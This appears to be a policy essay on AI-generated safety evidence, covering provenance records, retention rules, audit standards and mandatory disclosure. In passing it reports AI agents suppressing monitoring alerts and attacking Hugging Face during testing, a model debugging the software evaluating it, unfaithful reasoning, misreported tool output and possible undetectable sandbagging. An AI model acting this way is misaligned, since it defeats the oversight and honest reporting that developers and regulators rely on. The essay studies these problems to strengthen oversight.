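| Error rates | Tests for deliberate sabotage in other coding work | How often its repairs or analyses were wrong |
| Disagreements and failed runs | Nothing specific to the debugging | Whether staff rejected any of its changes or obtained different results without them |
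| Reliance | A judgement that the debugging posed no significant risk | Whether the release would have met Anthropic's standard without the affected tests |

A repair that staff checked on cases with known answers would hardly weaken the evidence, but an unreviewed change to how a program counted failures could make the published results wrong. Anthropic's paragraph is consistent with both possibilities.

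The three proposals would have revealed different parts of what happened. Charnock and Moreno's question about usage would have shown that the model worked on evaluations, but their question about expert review covers only the training pipeline. Chan and colleagues' survey could have recorded that AI analysis informed the release decision, and their defect records might have shown whether the repairs worked. Delaney and colleagues would have required Anthropic to explain missing evidence only if that evidence concerned deliberate misbehaviour.

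The AI Office may know more than the public, because the Code requires a Model Report to describe how the model was used in its own evaluation. Yet most of the information the public lacks would not need to be confidential. Without revealing any code or test content, Anthropic could publish the number of affected tests, the proportion of code changes that people reviewed, and whether the results stayed the same when staff ran the tests without the model's changes.

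## Keeping records so that AI-generated analyses can be re-examined

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered a score it had published a month earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An improved cheating detector had flagged three answers that the original detector had passed. Anthropic marked those three wrong instead of running the test again, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic presumably still had transcripts of the original runs, since the new detector could not have found the three answers from the score alone.

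The detector also flagged 11 answers in a version of the test where several agents worked together. This time Anthropic blocked the leaks, reran those 11 problems and found that the model still got eight of them right. The score on this version fell by 0.24 points, but it would have fallen by almost 0.9 if Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong. Anthropic could identify the suspect answers from the old runs, but it had to run the model again to find out which problems the model could solve without a leak.

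These corrections were small, and the test measured ability rather than safety. A grader model that missed a whole type of deception could distort a safety result far more, and the developer might not find out until a year after the release.

### Why a saved conclusion is not enough

A developer that keeps only an AI's conclusion may be unable to reproduce it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model grading the same transcript twice can give it a 3 the first time and a 5 the second. Turning the randomness off doesn't always make the answers identical. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The server was handling requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic, and a tiny difference early in an answer could alter everything after it. The company eliminated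 the variation by rewriting parts of the software.

A model may also become unavailable when its developer withdraws it, and one name can cover several versions. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training. Most results in the system card are for the final snapshot, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. A record that lists only "Opus 4.6" would not identify the snapshot behind those results. Recording only the name of a grader model would likewise not identify which version did the grading.

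Instructions and tools change too. A search tool returns different pages a month later, and Anthropic updates its grading criteria for each generation of models.

Saving the model's written reasoning only partly solves the problem, because the reasoning may not show what drove the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. They detected this by comparing its answers with and without the hints, which they could not have done from a stored transcript. When Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer to a maths problem, researchers had to examine the model's internal workings to trace the false answer to its source.

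### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a log of which model, version, instructions and human checks produced a piece of evidence. People might use it to read what the AI did, rerun the analysis with the same model, or repeat it with a different one. These uses require different parts of the record. In the table, the AI is a grader, so its inputs are the conversations it scored, and its own transcripts contain its reasoning and scores.

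| Part of the record | Reading | Rerunning with the same model | Repeating with a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name | The model itself, or access to it | Exact name, to choose a model with different blind spots |
| Instructions | Needed | Needed word for word | Needed, perhaps with adapted wording |
| Tools | A list, and what each tool returned | Working copies of the same versions | Similar tools, or the stored results |
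| Inputs | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Full transcripts | Needed | Needed to compare old and new scores | Needed to compare old and new scores |
| Settings, such as the amount of randomness | Helpful | Needed | Helpful |
| Human edits | Needed | Needed to separate the AI's work from people's | Needed to separate the AI's work from people's |
| Discarded runs | Needed | Needed to check whether the published run was typical | Helpful |

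A reviewer who reads the records can spot a leading instruction, a misunderstood conversation or a score that someone changed by hand. To find out how much the grader's scores vary or why it gave them, the reviewer has to rerun the grader. For instance, a reviewer who suspected favouritism could swap the labels on the conversations, as Anthropic did in its own test.

Rerunning the same grader would also reproduce its blind spots. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated model is a better way to find them, and it does not require the old grader. If the two models disagree, people can read the disputed conversations and decide which was right. A developer that has kept the inputs can do this whenever a better grader comes out.

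### What the laws require developers to keep

The retention periods in current rules cover little of this record, although they seem long. The table includes the rules for US company auditors for comparison.

| Rule | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Five years | Information redacted from published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Five years | Information redacted from published documents |
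| EU Code, evaluations | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | Detailed descriptions of the evaluations, with their results |
| EU Code, serious incidents | At least five years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later | Relevant information about the incident |
| US company audits | Seven years from the release of the audit report | Procedures, evidence, conclusions, and any contradicting information that the auditor identified |

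The retention duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to what a developer redacts, so it would not cover a grader's name if the transparency report never included it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same rule in New York.

New York's original act went much further, requiring developers to record and retain their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing, according to National Law Review. The New York State Senate's original text also required them to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The Senate's 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the article containing these duties. Morrison Foerster calls the new transparency reports identical to California's, which suggests that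 the replication duty did not survive. If so, New York gave up the provision that would have helped most in re-examining AI-graded tests.

The EU Code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to keep a detailed description of each evaluation, including its results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* also sets a ten-year period for documentation on high-risk AI systems, which applies from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. But the Code requires only a description of each evaluation, not transcripts, so a developer could record that "an automated grader scored 3,000 conversations and flagged 24" and delete the conversations.

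The Code arguably requires more. The AI Office can ask for additional random samples after it receives a Model Report, and a developer that had deleted its transcripts could not supply them, since rerunning the test would produce different conversations. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. However, it sets no period for keeping transcripts and does not mention keeping the grader. Neither the Code nor SB 53 plainly requires a developer to preserve the transcripts or the grader.

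The Code's incident rules are more specific about raw inputs and outputs. A signatory investigating a serious incident must describe the outputs that led to it and the inputs that produced them, and keep the relevant information for at least five years. So a developer might have to keep better records of a conversation that caused harm than of the safety test that failed to predict the harm.

### Records that an outsider can follow

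Auditors work to a higher standard. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version taking effect on 15 December 2026, requires audit records to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

Under the standard, an auditor who identifies information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue must keep it in the file, along with a record of what the team did about it. Team members who disagree with the conclusion should document their disagreement. Applied to a safety test, these rules would preserve an AI warning that staff overruled, and probably a worrying run that the developer had discarded.

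Auditors must assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing their report. After that they can add documents if they record the date, who added them and why, but they cannot remove any. If the file doesn't show that someone did the work, other evidence is needed, and "oral explanation alone does not constitute persuasive other evidence". Under the same rule, a developer whose staff remembered reading the transcripts would need other proof that they had.

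Documentation of a sample must also let a reader identify the items inspected. The PCAOB gives the example of a sales journal from which the auditor took every 40th invoice, starting at invoice 452. A developer could describe its human checks the same way, so that a reviewer could find and read the same transcripts.

The seven-year minimum comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's auditor shredded documents. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* quotes the act's requirement that documentation be "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached". The standard does not expressly require auditors to preserve the software they used. This omission matters more for a grader whose judgement nobody else can reproduce than for a program that matches invoices with payments, since another program should find the same mismatches.

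### How much space the records take

The cost of storage is not a good reason to discard transcripts. Suppose an audit produces 3,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. At an average of 4 bytes per token, they would take up 1.2 gigabytes. Storing them for ten years would cost about $3, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

Continuous monitoring produces far more text. If each of the billion or so decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August took 2,000 tokens to record, the month's log would fill 8 terabytes. Storing the log would cost about $160 a month, which is trivial for a company of that size.

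A grader model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one to two terabytes, roughly 800 to 1,700 times as much as the 3,000 transcripts. Storing it for ten years would still cost less than $5,000. Running it again would be more expensive, because it needs specialised chips and software that still works with it.

Storing the model's internal activity would be impractical. If a grader had 100 layers and produced 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, 300 million tokens would generate 600 terabytes. But a developer that has the weights can recalculate those numbers almost exactly by feeding a stored transcript back through the model, since the words are already fixed and the model makes no random choices. Transcripts and weights are therefore much more useful together than separately.

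### Security, privacy and lawsuits

The larger drawbacks come from what the records contain. Transcripts of weapons tests may include dangerous instructions, and transcripts of sabotage tests show which tricks worked. The weights of a retired grader are also worth stealing, particularly if it is a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. A developer would have to protect the weights for as long as it kept them, even after it had better models to sell.

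Test records are harder to keep when tests draw on real work, because they may contain personal data. OpenAI's simulated coding tests, for example, started from real past tasks, which could easily include names, private messages or passwords. EU data protection law generally allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, so a cautious privacy lawyer currently has good grounds for recommending deletion. A clear legal duty to retain test records would help. Developers could also replace names before a test begins, which is safer than editing the transcripts afterwards, when the edits might hide something important.

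Legal exposure is probably the strongest reason for a company to keep fewer records. Stored AI conversations can end up in court, as happened with the engineer who asked ChatGPT to clear 3M. In November 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. A safety team might reasonably worry that a plaintiff would find the one discarded run in which a grader had predicted the harm.

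US law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, but a company can often lawfully delete records on a routine schedule before any investigation begins. A short retention period therefore protects the company but makes it harder to find out later what went wrong, so developers should not set their own retention periods. A common rule would also ensure that no company is at a disadvantage because it alone kept complete records.

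### Detecting changes to the record

A reviewer who opens a record three years later needs to know that nobody has altered it. A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible using a hash of each entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone edits even one letter. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain from that point on. The developer could hide the change by rebuilding the chain, unless it had already sent the latest hash to a regulator. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents, because nobody can practically work out a long transcript from its hash.

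If the developer has to erase a transcript for privacy reasons, such a log can still keep the transcript's hash, with a dated explanation like the one that accompanies an addition to an audit file.

The log cannot prove that an entry is true or that the developer recorded every run. A developer could run a test five times and log only the best result. To prevent this, the testing software should create a numbered entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the score, so that an abandoned run leaves a visible gap. The AI systems involved should not be able to edit the log or switch it off. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 debug the software that was evaluating it, and a log kept by that software would have been open to the same doubts as the results.

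### Preserving retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and concern for the models' possible welfare. The commitment would also keep many of the models it uses as graders available for re-examination.

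The commitment may not cover every version that matters. The investigator in the Opus 4.6 audit was an unreleased helpful-only variant of Opus 4.5. That variant might be covered as a model in significant internal use, but a small classifier that screened the investigator's actions might not be. The commitment is also voluntary and would end if the company ceased to exist, so a regulator that wanted to rely on it might ask for a trusted third party to hold copies of important graders.

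Graders from other companies are harder to preserve. Anthropic does not hold the weights of GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, which scored some of its transcripts. If OpenAI or Google withdrew its model, Anthropic could no longer rerun that part of the test. Developers could address this by adding a grader with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but an outside researcher could still run it years later. It would also give the developer a fixed point of comparison when its main grader changed.

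### Research norms and current practice

Such records are usually incomplete for AI research agents built outside the large developers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. It found that teams had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Some teams may have kept traces without publishing them, so the survey measures only what outsiders can check.

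Better records are possible. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which began automating yeast experiments about two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and their origins in a form that other software could read.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, intended to make claims auditable rather than to certify that a system is safe. The code applies to the research record, meaning the materials, disclosures and documented practices behind a claim. A provenance record would supply much of this for an AI-generated analysis. The code also includes a four-level disclosure ladder to reconcile openness with commercial secrecy and the danger of publishing harmful information.

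In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent verification could be as high as about 28%. The papers were also published research, which may differ from developers' internal assessments. Even so, the findings are a reason not to assume that researchers will check one another's AI-generated results without being asked.

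Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem because a laboratory that follows the code alone takes on a burden that its competitors avoid. For record-keeping, that burden is mostly the risk of having embarrassing records when others have none. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every developer to keep inputs, instructions, settings, transcripts, human edits and discarded runs for ten years, the period the EU Code already uses for descriptions. The grader should remain available for at least as long as anyone uses a model whose release depended on its scores.

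## Would mandatory disclosure prevent premature reliance on AI?

Reliance on AI is premature when a developer bases a safety decision on AI-produced evidence before it has good reason to trust that evidence. A disclosure law would prevent this only if several conditions were all met. The developer would have to know that it relied on AI and report it truthfully. Someone able to judge the report would have to read it and have some way to impose consequences for a bad decision. The developer would also have to foresee all this early enough to decide differently.

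Each step from disclosure to a changed plan depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers truthfully report 80% of cases of premature reliance and that a competent person reads half of those reports. The reader has leverage in 40% of the cases they read about, and the developer changes its plans in half of those. Disclosure would then prevent 8% of premature reliance. Reporting every case truthfully would raise that only to 10%, while doubling how often the reader has leverage would raise it to 16%.

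### Whether developers would report truthfully

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of completing the trial. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41% on time and for 64% overall. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone. Companies did better than universities, which is mildly encouraging for AI. But outsiders can't check whether people read a set of transcripts the way they can look up whether a trial has posted results.

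A developer also cannot report what it has not noticed. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped July's intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Similarly, even an honest safety team can't disclose that an AI rewrote the team's scoring program if the team doesn't know it happened.

The most direct evidence on how AI developers describe their own conduct comes from revisions to their safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them, which accompanied eight of the revisions. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, a reader could not have learned from the account which commitment had changed and in which direction. The accounts omitted about half of these changes entirely. For the rest, they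 mentioned only the general type of commitment or left out the direction or substance of the change.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70% could not be identified from the companies' accounts, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, but described the levels in its announcement as "sharpened". Zhu does not conclude that companies meant to hide the changes, since the staff who write these accounts may be keener on the new measures.

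SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it is hard to tell whether this has helped. The unidentifiable share was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A rule on AI reliance could similarly require each report to list what has changed in the graders, their instructions and the human checks since the previous report.

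The study is a good example of disclosing AI's role. It reports that Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and that only the author coded the changes independently. Claude therefore helped judge revisions by Anthropic, its developer, among others. On a sample of 50 commitments, coding by two other Claude models gave unidentifiable shares of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in the final coding. This disclosure lets readers see that the result doesn't depend on one model and that it hasn't been tested against another human reader.

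### Whether anyone able to judge would read the reports

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the best-known case against mandated disclosure, first in a 2011 article and then in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it, and that these conditions rarely all hold. Each new disclosure also leaves people with less attention for the others. Legislators like disclosure because it looks like action and requires little of them, so it can take the place of a rule that would work better. Plenty of evidence shows that people don't read what is disclosed. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visits to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

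Richard Craswell (2013) argues that disclosure can improve what sellers do even if it does not improve most buyers' choices. A few attentive readers may be enough to produce this effect. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) found that disclosure works best when the information fits into decisions that users already make, and when the company can see how those users respond.

These replies are fairly persuasive for AI safety reports, which are meant for specialists, and such readers exist. For example, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't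 fully explain the low scores.

But even these readers often could not tell what a company had promised. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. They also scored the companies' documents, and the companies may act differently in practice.

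California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, now has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues.

### Whether the reader has leverage

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was a leading example of disclosure that worked. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the illness figures with more data and found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

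Restaurant grades had nearly ideal conditions for disclosure because a government inspector awarded them, customers saw them at the door, and those customers could easily eat somewhere else. An AI developer, however, would write its own report on its reliance on AI, and few of the people a dangerous model might harm could avoid the risk by choosing a competitor.

Evidence from mine safety is more encouraging. From 2010, US law required companies that owned mines to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the mine regulator already published the same information. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that citations for violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at these companies' mines, compared with other mines. The financial reports brought the violations to the attention of investors, who could sell their shares or press managers to act. This suggests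 that the effect of a disclosure can depend as much on who receives it as on what it contains.

In its first year, SB 53 gave people who read developers' disclosures little power to hold developers to them. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project could spot a possible breach because OpenAI had published a commitment, but the commitment was vague enough to give OpenAI a defence.

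The Hugging Face attack was a more serious test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. LawAI, a legal research group, found that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, and it was unclear whether the attack met all of that category's conditions. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

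California then used other laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

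The choice of law matters partly because the remedies differ. For a large developer, SB 53's maximum penalty is less than a day's revenue. A developer might accept that penalty to release a model a week earlier, but a court order to change how it tests models would be a much greater burden.

### Whether the developer would decide differently

Disclosure can make the person disclosing behave worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly from a distance, with advice from people who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough, and their guesses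 were worse than those of volunteers who didn't know.

The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt a warning made it fair to exaggerate, or may have exaggerated more because they expected the volunteers to discount their advice. Developers could react in either way. For example, they might feel less obliged to choose a strict grader once they have disclosed that an AI graded their tests.

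However, these advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest, and they faced no penalty for bad advice. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients could punish advisers. A frontier developer can choose how much to rely on AI, so its position is closer to that of the advisers in these two experiments, provided that someone can penalise it.

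Public scoring has had an uneven effect on AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information and several published details for the first time. In the December 2025 edition it fell to about 40. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the lower score may overstate the decline in disclosure, but the earlier improvement wasn't secure.

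A developer can also disclose a serious weakness and release the model anyway. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to reliably catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose, then released it.

### Reports that arrive after the work has begun

A report due at release would arrive after the developer had started using the model internally. By then the model may have graded its successor's tests, written training data or repaired evaluation software. If the regulator objected to the grading then, the developer might have to repeat months of training, so it would resist much harder than it would have at the start.

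Models that are never released would not trigger such a report. One of the two models OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The confidential summaries required by SB 53 do cover internal use, but they are usually due only every three months. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, its agents would make more than three billion decisions between summaries.

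A better time to report would be before an AI first takes on a particular safety job, such as grading tests that look for hidden goals. The developer could briefly notify the regulator which model would do the job, how it had tested the model for that purpose and what people would check. The regulator could then object while the developer could still easily choose a different grader. Because the developer could not yet know whether a later decision would rely on the results, it would need to report that reliance when it made the decision.

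### How a disclosure duty could backfire

Developers might adopt a standard phrase, such as "AI systems supported our evaluations under human oversight". Something similar happened under California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about certain chemicals. Businesses can be sued for omitting a warning, while adding an unnecessary one costs them almost nothing, so warnings appear on a huge range of products and buildings. A developer could likewise declare reliance on AI in every decision. Requiring numbers, such as a grader's error rate, would make it harder to get by with a standard phrase.

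A developer might also avoid useful AI tests so that it had less to disclose. For example, it might replace a large automated test with a few scenarios run by hand, which would give a less reliable result. A rule could reduce this temptation by requiring developers to report the size and known weaknesses of human-run tests as well. Without that requirement, a small human-run test could look safer than a large automated one.

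Finally, companies and the public might treat disclosure as permission. If a regulator received a report and did not respond, the developer could later claim that the government had known about the practice and accepted it. A law could state that receiving a report is not approval, but it would be harder to stop journalists and customers from assuming that it is.

### What a record can do even if few people read it

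California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company's statement can matter later even if it attracted little attention at the time. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with what he alleges the company did. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A mandatory record of each assessment would leave a developer less room to decide afterwards what to hand over.

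The lawsuit also shows why voluntary disclosure can be risky. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers could decide to publish less, unless a mandatory rule removed that option.

Written claims also help whistleblowers. An employee who knows that nobody read the transcripts has a much stronger complaint if the company reported that staff had read 500 of them. But the employee also needs protection, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group that SB 53 protects.

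Reviewers can use the record only if it stays available. Zhu found nine cases in which developers had replaced a published file with a changed version under the same label or web address. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document, so outsiders could read its list of changes but not check it against those versions. A regulator should keep its own dated copy of every report.

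Mandatory disclosure could also inform legislators. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. Reports on AI reliance could provide such evidence even if they changed no decisions in their first year. If they showed that most developers had never measured their graders' error rates, lawmakers would have a good case for requiring such measurements.

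### Duties that disclosure could trigger

Disclosure would depend less on a reader's reaction if reporting reliance automatically triggered a further duty. The table compares five possibilities.

| Duty | When it would apply | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The decision relies on a grader with no measured error rate | The regulator has time to object | The delay is wasted if nobody examines the evidence |
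| Human-only check | An AI's scores are needed to justify the decision | People catch mistakes they can recognise | People may miss rare or subtle mistakes |
| Repeat with an unrelated AI | Several results come from one family of models | A second model exposes some blind spots | Both may have learned the same mistakes |
| Outside audit | The decision would fail the developer's own standard without AI-produced evidence | Someone independent tests the argument | The auditor may lack time or full access |
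| Live monitoring | The developer runs a powerful model in training or tests | Staff can stop harm as it happens | Most of the monitoring would itself depend on AI |

Two of these already have some support. Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits. OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Neither duty focuses on AI-produced safety evidence, though an auditor could be told to examine it.

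Drug regulation offers a model for the waiting period. In the United States, a company generally has to wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before it can start testing a new drug on people. The trial can then begin unless the agency has put it on hold. Developers would probably oppose a similar delay, since Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

In a human-only check, people would judge a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's scores. At 20 minutes each, 300 transcripts would take 100 hours, or about half a week for a team of five. If the team found no grading errors, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. The check would be less reliable for detecting rare dangers. If 12 of 2,400 transcripts contained sabotage, a sample of 300 would have about a 20% chance of including none. The team should therefore also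 judge some transcripts with planted sabotage.

I would combine the two duties by letting a developer end the waiting period early if it completed a human-only check that met a standard set in advance. Developers would then have a reason to test their graders before a release was urgent, and the regulator could concentrate on the cases where nobody had tested them.

 A developer that did neither would simply have to wait.

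A more burdensome duty gives a developer more reason to deny that it relied on AI. If the prospect of a delay halved truthful reporting in the opening example, from 80% to 40%, the duty would still apply to 40% of premature decisions. Disclosure alone would prevent only 8%, though a delay or a check would not stop every bad decision it applied to. Presuming reliance unless the developer shows otherwise would make denial harder. A penalty for false reports that exceeds the developer's gain from an earlier release would also discourage denial.
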